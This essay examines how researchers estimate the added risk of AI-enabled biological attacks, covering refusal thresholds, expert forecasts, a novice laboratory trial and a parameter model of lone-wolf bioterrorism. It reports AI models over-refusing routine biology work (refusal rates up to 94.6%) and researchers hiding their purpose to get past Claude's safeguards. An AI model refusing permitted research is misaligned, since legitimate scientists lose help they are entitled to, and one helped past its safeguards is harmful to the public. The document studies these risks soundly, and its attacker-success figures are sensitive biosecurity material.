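# Cost-benefit estimates of AI-enabled biological misuse

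## What is being estimated, and what decision would the number serve?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help biologists search the literature, plan experiments and analyse data. The same help could enable someone to start an epidemic, on purpose or by accident. Since 2024, several research groups have estimated how much AI raises the yearly chance of such a human-caused epidemic. Each study sets its own minimum death toll for what counts as an epidemic, and one converts the increase in risk into dollars. These estimates are most directly useful to AI developers, who have to choose which biology requests their models refuse.

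Any line a developer draws between requests to allow and requests to refuse will get some cases wrong. A strict setting refuses a graduate student's ordinary question about viral immunity, and a loose one allows a request that should have been stopped. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) named this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Sorting requests is harder than usual in biology, because a request can look perfectly legitimate and still be part of a dangerous project. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, some researchers tried to hide the purpose of their work from the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude, and one scientist reportedly wanted help drafting a grant proposal.

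Developers differ widely in how much biology work their models refuse. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) tested 19 leading models on the same 141 biology prompts in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with files and software, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and surrounding software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Agents that refused more hazardous tasks generally refused more routine ones too (the correlation was 0.91). Refusing a routine task is not necessarily a mistake, because Wintermute and colleagues deliberately chose research with some potential for misuse. Half of the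 16 authors also list an affiliation with American Wetware or LatchBio, companies that would presumably gain from fewer refusals.

### Two thresholds

Two separate choices go by the name of "threshold", and an estimate that helps with one may be useless for the other.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the point where a model gives novices meaningful help towards known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each treated recent models as past a threshold of this kind, as a precaution and without claiming proof. Extra safeguards therefore already apply at those two companies, and the open question is what those safeguards should block.

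The refusal threshold is the line beyond which a model or its filter declines a biology request. Developers enforce it by training the model to decline and by running a separate filter that screens what users send and what the model returns. They can set different thresholds for different users. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological questions into three sets. General users should get no answer on a very narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. A larger set of dual-use methods, which serve both medicine and misuse, should be open to verified researchers. A model should always answer everything else, including general questions about risky subjects. Wintermute and colleagues likewise think that an open consumer assistant and a restricted platform for verified scientists call for different standards.

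### The quantities, in one invented example

If 5 in 100 science graduates could complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and a library, and 15 in 100 could complete it with a new AI model, the model's uplift would be 10 percentage points. Uplift is how much access to an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with other tools such as the internet, so it depends on which tools the model is compared with. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) calls for evaluators to ask what a model adds beyond search engines. It cites two small early studies in which people with a chatbot showed no statistically significant improvement in planning attacks over people with a search engine. OpenAI's reference point is the tools of 2021. As AI becomes part of ordinary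 search, comparing a model with this year's tools will show less uplift than comparing the same model with those of 2021.

Uplift describes people's performance on a task, not the probability of an epidemic. Suppose that without a new AI model, the world faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a human-caused epidemic. This is the baseline risk. If the developer releases the model without safeguards and the yearly probability rises to 3 in 1,000, the marginal risk, which is the part the AI capability adds, is 2 in 1,000.

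Suppose also that such an epidemic would kill a million people on average. Multiplying its yearly probability by that toll gives 1,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 3,000 with the model, so the model accounts for 2,000. With the model, the actual toll would be zero in nearly all years and a million about once in three centuries. The calculation treats the added risk as equal to 2,000 certain deaths every year, which not everyone will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that regulators who limit fatalities in other industries tend to set several pairs of likelihood and severity rather than rely on one average.

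A cost-benefit analysis compares the gains and losses from a choice in a single unit, usually money. Analysts usually convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people give up for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of the cut. At a hypothetical VSL of $10 million, the model's marginal risk comes to $20 billion a year.

Now give the developer two possible filters:

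| | Expected deaths prevented per year | Value at $10 million each | Value of research blocked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 1,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Broad filter | 1,200 | $12 billion | $6 billion |

Both filters are better than no filter, but the narrow one has a higher net benefit than the broad one. The broad filter prevents 200 more deaths, a benefit valued at $2 billion, but it also blocks an additional $5 billion worth of research.

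The $20 billion total shows only that some safeguard is worth having, which is a question about the capability threshold. To choose between the filters, the developer needs to know how much risk each one removes. *Marginal* risk in the usual sense doesn't provide this, because it compares the whole model with no model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes the missing figure. In it, the developer estimates the risk without the AI assistant, then the risk with it, and finally the risk that remains once safeguards have made misuse slower and more laborious. To set a refusal threshold, the developer would have to repeat the last estimate for every threshold it is considering, and then work out how much legitimate users would lose under each one.

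Estimates of the whole risk can help developers decide where to set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe doing this with a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A developer could set a similar limit for epidemics, model the routes from a capability to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which Koessler and colleagues think can make thresholds too restrictive. They still think risk estimates should only inform where capability thresholds are set, because the estimates are so unreliable.

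### From test result to threshold

Getting from a laboratory trial to a refusal rule takes five steps, and each step requires an input that the previous one did not provide.

| From | To | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Change in yearly probability | How many people would try, how far success in a test carries over to real conditions, how often an attempt ends in an epidemic |
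| Change in yearly probability | Expected deaths | How many people such an epidemic would kill |
| Expected deaths | Money | A price for small reductions in the risk of death |
| Money | Comparison with lost benefits | The value of the research that a filter blocks |
| Comparison | Threshold | A rule for choosing, including what to do when the estimates are very uncertain |

Published work covers parts of this chain. Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, covers the most of it in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He begins with a hypothetical trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points, adds a test of attack planning, and ends at roughly $100 billion of expected harm a year. He wants the estimate to inform the decision, but his analysis stops before the decision itself. He counts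 only deliberate attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, and only outbreaks that kill more than 10,000 within three years, so he suggests reading any result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from such a system. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked panels of forecasters to estimate the yearly probability directly.

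Pannu and colleagues want evaluations to cover large-scale harm to the public regardless of human intent, which would include laboratory accidents. A baseline that includes accidents and state programmes measures something quite different from Righetti's, so a marginal risk from one study cannot be compared with a baseline from another.

Anterola and colleagues define expected harm as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. The effect of AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. They estimated the terms for cyberattacks, with heavy caveats, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support any numerical floor for developers to share. One reason is that existing tests concentrate on the stages of a biological attack that depend on information, and a large gain there may barely change the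 overall chance of success while the physical stages remain hard. They also chose to measure harm in casualties rather than dollars, because the conversion would add a parameter that people can contest. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) had similar doubts. Biological data are uncertain, and much laboratory skill is tacit (people learn it by doing and seldom write it down), so both the uplift and a credible baseline are hard to establish.

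Weak inputs are one reason to distrust the final number, but people also disagree about what the exercise would achieve even with better inputs. Righetti argues that a simple model, unlike an opaque assessment, lets people identify and debate the assumptions they disagree about. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

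On the other view, the choice is still made, but in setting the inputs, where fewer people will notice it. Koessler and colleagues also take this worry seriously. A company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these, and measurement can't settle those questions. Wintermute and colleagues hold that the acceptable level of dual-use risk depends on human values and governance norms, and that better detection of hazards would not determine it.

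The comparison of the two filters could support either stricter or looser filtering, depending on the assumptions. Someone who values preventing a death at $30 million would switch to the broad filter, because the 200 extra prevented deaths would be worth $6 billion, against $5 billion of lost research. Someone who thinks the model adds a tenth as much risk would find that even the narrow filter only breaks even. With the worksheet, these two people could see within minutes which assumptions they disagree about, but a biologist who is told only that her request failed a cost-benefit test couldn't tell which ones she disagrees with.

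## What did expert panels forecast, and how have the forecasts held up?

The study by Williams and colleagues, which asked panels directly for the yearly probability, came from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and combine predictions. FRI later ran a second survey that also asked people to predict the outcome of a laboratory trial. Some of the panels' predictions have since been tested, with mixed results.

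### The 2025 panel

The July 2025 study surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, which had early access to the results. FRI recruited the experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology labs, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Recruiting at AI-biosecurity workshops probably biases a panel towards people who already worry about the subject. But the superforecasters, whom FRI invited for their results in geopolitical tournaments, gave similar answers.

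Everyone estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated it under thirteen scenarios about AI, in which a model had achieved some stated result by the first quarter of 2026. Those answers are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities given on the assumption that some stated event has occurred. The median expert gave these figures, among others:

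| Assumption | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and a package of safeguards is in force | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year works out at one such epidemic every 330 years or so, and 1.5% at one every 67 years.

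The median expert forecast a slightly higher risk if a model matched virologists on a troubleshooting test (1.5%) than if half of non-experts could make a living influenza virus with AI (1.25%), and some of the other scenarios came out at a similar level. With 46 respondents, the difference between 1.25% and 1.5% is too small to mean anything. It is harder to explain why the influenza forecast wasn't much higher, as one would expect, since that scenario means a great many people can already make an actual virus, while the test only shows that a model can answer questions. Perhaps many respondents settled on "several times the baseline" for any alarming capability, without much regard to how alarming it was. Or they may have thought that non-experts would mostly make strains that wouldn't spread far, and taken the test result as a sign of broader progress in AI.

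FRI's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval measures how precisely a sample of 46 people estimates the median expert opinion, not how much the experts disagreed. The amount of disagreement matters more for deciding how much to trust the median, and in FRI's later survey the experts disagreed very widely.

The 0.4% in the bottom row depends on three safeguards being in force together. AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections. They would also defend the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. With all three in place, the forecast risk returned close to baseline whether AI had enabled 10%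 or 50% of non-experts to make the virus.

FRI's headline figure covers the whole package, so it can't be attributed to any one measure. That makes it less useful to an AI developer, who controls only some of the package. It is even less useful for setting a refusal threshold, because the scenario doesn't specify which biology requests the models would decline. Both a narrow filter and a broad one would fit the scenario, provided that users couldn't get around them.

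The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The panel's package included mandatory screening across the major economies, so one country's rules would meet that condition only in part.

### The virology test

The troubleshooting test in FRI's scenario is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to measure practical know-how. It has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. When SecureBio gave portions of it to three dozen leading experts, they averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

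Most of FRI's panel expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Most also expected AI to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then compared the teams with OpenAI's o3 and found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. While the panel was making its forecasts, Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the forecasting study, was testing AI systems on these questions without the panel's knowledge. FRI thinks AI has probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

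TIME combined the two findings under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts said the risk would be 1.5% if AI passed the test, and AI has passed it. That implies a current risk of 1.5% only if the experts were right about what passing the test would lead to, and the trial that Active Site ran that summer gives some reason to doubt that they were.

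### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether a chatbot's knowledge of biology improves its user's laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Righetti, whose dollar estimate starts from a hypothetical trial much like this one, was a senior author.

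Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of goals and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. Nobody told them how to reach the goals. The five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

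Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two rates at 0.79, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The trial was too small for the success rates it ended up with. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, and recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result showed no significant difference between the groups, but this is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

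Some of the other measurements favoured AI:

- In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of significance. Among people who attended nearly all sessions it was 79.7% against 62.5%, which met it.
- The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.
- When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them.
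- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the gain at 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval (the range in which the model places the true value with 95% probability) from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished, so the 1.4 estimate deserves less weight than if they had chosen the model in advance. Together, though, these results suggest a modest benefit. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but it didn't help enough of them finish.

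### What the forecasters had expected

Before the trial's results were known, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks are below, alongside the trial designers' planning assumptions.

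| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts did better than the virologists but worse than the superforecasters. The virologists did worst even though they know the work, maybe because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy.

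The median forecaster expected AI to raise novices' success rate from 12% to 27%, a 2.25-fold increase. That ratio lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the forecasters may have been right about the proportional gain. They were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI's help. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate for people like them could plausibly be as high as about 13%, but not 27%. This error matters for the later steps of a risk estimate, because multiplying the number of capable people by a number of attempts requires the absolute rate.

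Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies too. The trial's designers made the same mistake after consulting experts and running pilot tests.

### Too low on the test, too high on the laboratory

FRI's panels underestimated how soon AI would answer virology questions as well as the best human teams, and overestimated how many novices would succeed in a laboratory with AI's help. The models available to participants in the trial included o3, which had matched the top team. An AI can evidently answer virology questions as well as experts and still be of limited use to novices in a laboratory.

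Part of the explanation is that virologists wrote the test in technical language and included in each question the details that an expert would think relevant. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and recognise a bad answer. Even without any laboratory work, novices using AI can do much worse than the models alone. According to the Hindustan Times, biology novices using AI scored 28% on the virology test in a study by the research division of Scale AI, an American company, while the latest models working alone score between 55% and 61%. These figures may not come from the same models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

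The rest of the explanation is more disputed, and it determines how long the trial's result will remain informative. Biologists often say that laboratory skill is tacit, which would mean that a chatbot can't teach it through text, however good the text becomes. Some of the trial's evidence fits this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that a written description doesn't. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than people who used it less. The AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping between the second week and the eighth.

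But the models also often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for molecular cloning, so the AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner but got them right no more often. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told the newspaper that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that incorrect advice was frequent and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Their summary graphic shows the accuracy of advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026, with a 2026 model choosing correctly where an earlier one had chosen wrongly.

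The trial's result will go out of date as models improve if wrong advice was the main obstacle in 2025, but it will last longer if the obstacle was manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues' evidence suggests that at least part of the obstacle is already shrinking, though it measures the quality of models' written advice, not how well novices perform with it. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience for protection is a mistake. Both pieces come from SecureBio, which also developed the virology test, so they are not independent. Repeating the trial with newer models would provide better evidence than either, but no repeat seems to have appeared by late 2026.

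Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst case. It concerns novices with a four-hour introduction to AI, and 40% of those who had AI never uploaded an image to a model. The trial did not test trained biologists with AI. Other features of the study made success easier than it would be outside the trial. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning task, and let participants do each task separately without having to combine them. Nobody knows whether these advantages outweigh the participants' inexperience and limited use of AI.

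### Why 1.5% is not the effect of passing the test

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast would not show how much the capability adds to the risk. Suppose, to take an invented case, that AI progress will be either fast or slow, and that AI passes the virology test by 2026 only if progress is fast:

| AI progress | Chance | Risk of an epidemic in 2028 | Passes the test by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
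| Fast | 20% | 1.1% | Yes |
| Slow | 80% | 0.1% | No |

The overall risk is 0.2 × 1.1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.3%, the same as the median expert's baseline. A forecaster who believed this table would put the risk at 1.1% if AI passes the test, almost four times the baseline. But if all the extra danger under fast progress came from something else, such as AI agents that can plan and run experiments by themselves, passing the test would not itself add to the risk. It would only be a sign of how far AI had come, so a developer that stopped its models from answering troubleshooting questions would leave the risk at 1.1%.

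The distortion could also make forecasts too low. If a model passes a worrying test, companies and governments may add safeguards, and a forecaster who expects this will give a lower conditional risk than the capability would cause without them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions in 2025. To isolate the effect of a capability, forecasters would have to compare two worlds that differ only in that capability, which are hard to imagine consistently. FRI's safeguard question comes closer to this comparison than its question about the test, since it keeps the AI capability fixed and changes the protections.

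There is a related problem with subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% and calling the difference marginal risk. The subtraction needs a baseline without the AI capability, but FRI's 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 as the experts expected it to be, including whatever chance they gave to AI having the capability by then. For a single forecaster the quantities are related as follows, where *p* is the chance that AI passes the test in time:

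overall risk = *p* × (risk if AI passes) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it does not)

With an overall risk of 0.3%, a conditional risk of 1.5% and a *p* of 10%, the risk if AI does not pass is about 0.17%, which makes the gap 1.33 percentage points instead of 1.2. This correction is small but would grow with *p*. Under the formula, *p* cannot exceed 20%, because a higher value would make the risk without the capability negative. A median expert who expected AI to pass after 2030 was therefore reasonably consistent, though the medians of a whole panel need not fit the formula exactly.

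Once AI had passed the test, a forecaster who stood by these answers should have raised the overall risk to about 1.5%. FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had. The later survey gives a rough idea of the answer. Active Site first approached FRI in August 2025, after FRI had published the o3 result, so the 77 forecasters gave their answers when the condition was already known to have been met. Their median estimate was a 0.3% risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. That event is broader than the one in the July 2025 study, and should be more likely.

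This is weak evidence, because the panel had different members, some of them may not have heard about o3, and AI companies had since added safeguards. Still, there is no sign of a fivefold increase. Either these forecasters never shared the earlier experts' view of what the test meant, or people don't act on that view once the condition is met.

### Scoring a forecast of something that almost never happens

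Waiting for 2028 will not settle which estimate was right. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, even though the second forecast is five times the first.

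A quiet year favours the 0.3% forecaster over the 1.5% forecaster by a factor of only about 1.012, because the first gave it a probability of 0.997 and the second gave it 0.985. It would take nearly 250 quiet years in a row, with the risk staying constant, for the evidence to reach 20 to 1. An epidemic in 2028 would be more informative, but it would favour the 1.5% forecaster by only five to one and would not refute the 0.3% forecast. Investigators might also disagree about whether people had caused it. If AI never enables half of non-experts to make influenza, the forecasts that assume it can't be scored.

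Anterola and colleagues contrast biological risk with cybersecurity, where experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents. The rate of attempted sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero, so a panel has to reason about attacks that haven't occurred. They recommend training panel members in calibration (giving probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true) and including weapons experts and biodefence workers as well as biosecurity researchers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, treats calibration against real outcomes as unresolved. Workshop participants considered using skilled forecasters as a partial substitute for domain experts, and using language models to simulate experts. But groups of human experts disagree with each other, so it isn't clear what the simulated experts should be compared with.

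In FRI's later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less (one epidemic in 20,000 years), and another quarter put it at 1% or more (one in a century), a 200-fold difference. The median was 0.3%, but few forecasters held a view close to it.

FRI deals with this problem by scoring people on questions that do resolve, then looking at how the accurate forecasters answered the question that doesn't. Parry and colleagues picked the 15 people who did best on twelve questions about the trial. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none was a virologist. Their median forecast for the outbreak was 0.18%, a little below the whole group's, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference. Skill at predicting how many students will manage to clone a piece of DNA may not carry over to predicting how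 many people want to start an epidemic. The cut-off of 15 people was also arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge.

### How the forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the original survey, FRI told the forecasters how the trial had turned out and asked again about the outbreak. Sixty-five of the 77 replied. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

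The fall in the main median is weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it appears. The main text gives 0.3% as the original median of all 77 forecasters, but judging by a footnote, a chart uses 0.2% for the same group because different people were counted. Leaving out the 12 people who didn't reply would by itself change the median by about a tenth of a percentage point. Counts of individuals are better evidence, since nearly three times as many forecasters lowered their estimates as raised them. The forecasts also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers by then, which can make forecasts converge without making them more accurate.

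FRI also asked forecasters how the results of a later trial would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled the forecast risk, which makes sense if attackers need more than skill. Most forecasters thought that success in the trial's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to construct an influenza virus, and less closely with an actual outbreak.

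In the July 2025 study, forecasters associated a model's score on a written test with a fivefold increase in risk. In the later study, they associated much more direct evidence, half of all novices succeeding in a laboratory, with about a fourfold increase, and a fivefold gain in practical skill with only a doubling. The panels and wordings differ, but it is hard to see how both sets of numbers could be right. I lean towards the later forecasts, because the forecasters were responding to evidence closer to the danger and had just learned how wrong they could be.

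Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, defended the July 2025 results to TIME by saying that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic", even if the exact numbers deserve scepticism. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of the forecasts, since the median forecaster in both surveys thought that more capable AI meant more risk. It gives less support to the size of the increase, which a cost-benefit calculation depends on. With a forecast of 0.7% instead of 1.5%, the same safeguard would prevent far fewer expected deaths, and a developer could justify blocking much less research to prevent them.

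Parry and colleagues give a better reason to ask such questions, which is that the answers can improve. The superforecasters came close on the internet-only group, predicting 8% when the result was 6.6%, and most people who changed their view after the trial moved toward the evidence. In a newer forecast that can also be checked, the median forecaster expects that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site's trial were repeated with 2026 models, and half of the forecasters gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030 the median is 11%. The 2026 range is narrow for people who had recently expected 27%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the advice has become more accurate, which is a reason to think the forecasts may be too low this time.

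## How is a test result turned into expected deaths per year?

FRI's forecasters gave the chance of an epidemic as a single number, which doesn't show the beliefs behind it. Righetti's model splits the chance into parts that people can look up or argue about separately, then multiplies them together. It covers only "lone wolf" attacks, in which a few people act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, using a virus that spreads from person to person. A test of an AI system can measure some of the parts, but the rest have to come from other evidence or judgment.

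### Six numbers

| Parameter | Meaning | Main evidence | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: actors | People with a given education who could afford a laboratory | US degree statistics, scaled up to the world | High |
| L: laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Expert estimates, surveys, error rates in other technical work | Low |
| O: operational success | Share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles | Databases of terrorist plots and other crimes | Medium |
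| R: radicalisation | Share who would try in a given year | Past cases, other rare kinds of violence | Low |
| E: escalation | Chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people | Mostly private conversations with experts | Low |
| D: damage | Deaths if it does | Records of natural epidemics | High |

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and other adults.

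The head count is the most certain input. Universities in the United States award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates and 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. Righetti multiplied these by the number of graduating classes still of working age, giving older biologists less weight because their training is out of date. He then removed people who couldn't afford the equipment and scaled the result up to the world. This gave about 100,000 biologists, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

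Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. The estimate is for a virus about as complex as influenza, and it assumes a working laboratory and no police intervention. Twelve experts in an earlier study had put the chance of success at 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. Answers from FRI's 2025 panel implied about 11% for biologists and 1% for STEM graduates. As a check, Righetti used error rates from other technical work, such as surgery, to guess how often someone would get through a long procedure without a mistake that ruins it. This gave 13% for the more skilled group and 0.02% for the less skilled. He settled on 20% and 1%.

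These rates account for people giving up. Righetti looked at how long terrorists had spent preparing attacks and, as a check, at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He estimates that of the attackers who put in a month of work, about a third would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. Yet in FRI's survey, 63% of the success expected of STEM graduates came from people who would work for at least a year. An AI system that helped only these unusually patient people would not change the total much. To do that, it would have to help people succeed in the few months before most of them quit.

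Righetti estimated the chance of operational success in several ways. One was to treat it as four obstacles with a 30% chance of failure at each, which leaves about a 25% chance of getting past all four. Another was to use a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which 10 of 48 individuals seeking biological agents succeeded. He also looked at 23 sophisticated heists, of which five failed, but treated their success rate as an upper limit because professional thieves are better resourced. He adjusted the estimates upwards because someone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably more capable than average.

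To estimate radicalisation, Righetti counted roughly two STEM graduates over 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, or about 0.01 per million people per year. Publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents come to about 0.1 per million Americans per year. He assigned biologists a higher rate, 0.3 per million, because they know more about epidemic weapons and are more likely to succeed.

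The escalation figure of about 20% comes from three rough estimates: a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that it then takes off. FRI's panel split into two camps on the first estimate, and Righetti gave the panel little weight. He leaves out much of his reasoning because speculation about particular viruses could help an attacker, though he offers some decision makers more detail on request. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents most readers from checking one of the six numbers.

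Righetti based his damage estimate on the death tolls of natural epidemics. In most of the sources, the average is between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, or between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if epidemics that kill over 100 million are left out. His central value is 2.5 million, with a 90% credible interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

### Multiplying them out

Righetti's main scenario, "AI Lab and Ops Coach", combines two hypothetical test results. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, AI helps STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores 7 out of 9 ("satisfactory") on average. Teams with only the internet had scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

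| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L), baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success (L), with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success (O), both cases | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year, per million (R), baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year, per million (R), with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

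Escalation stays at 20% and damage at 2.5 million deaths in both cases.

Righetti labels the operational row "% would still be caught or stopped", but he uses it as the percentage who succeed. His count of about 22,000 capable biologists only makes sense if roughly two-thirds of them succeed. For the other two groups, his report gives 33% in the summary table, 26% in the later tables and 50% in a sentence in the main text. The figures here use 33% unless otherwise stated.

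In the baseline, 20% of 150,000 biologists could make the virus and 67% of those could get past the other obstacles, which leaves about 20,000 people. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, they would carry out 0.006 attacks a year. The same steps give 0.002 for STEM graduates and 0.0007 for everyone else, for a total of 0.0087 attacks a year, or about one every 115 years. One in five attacks would start an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.17%, close to the 0.15% that Righetti reports.

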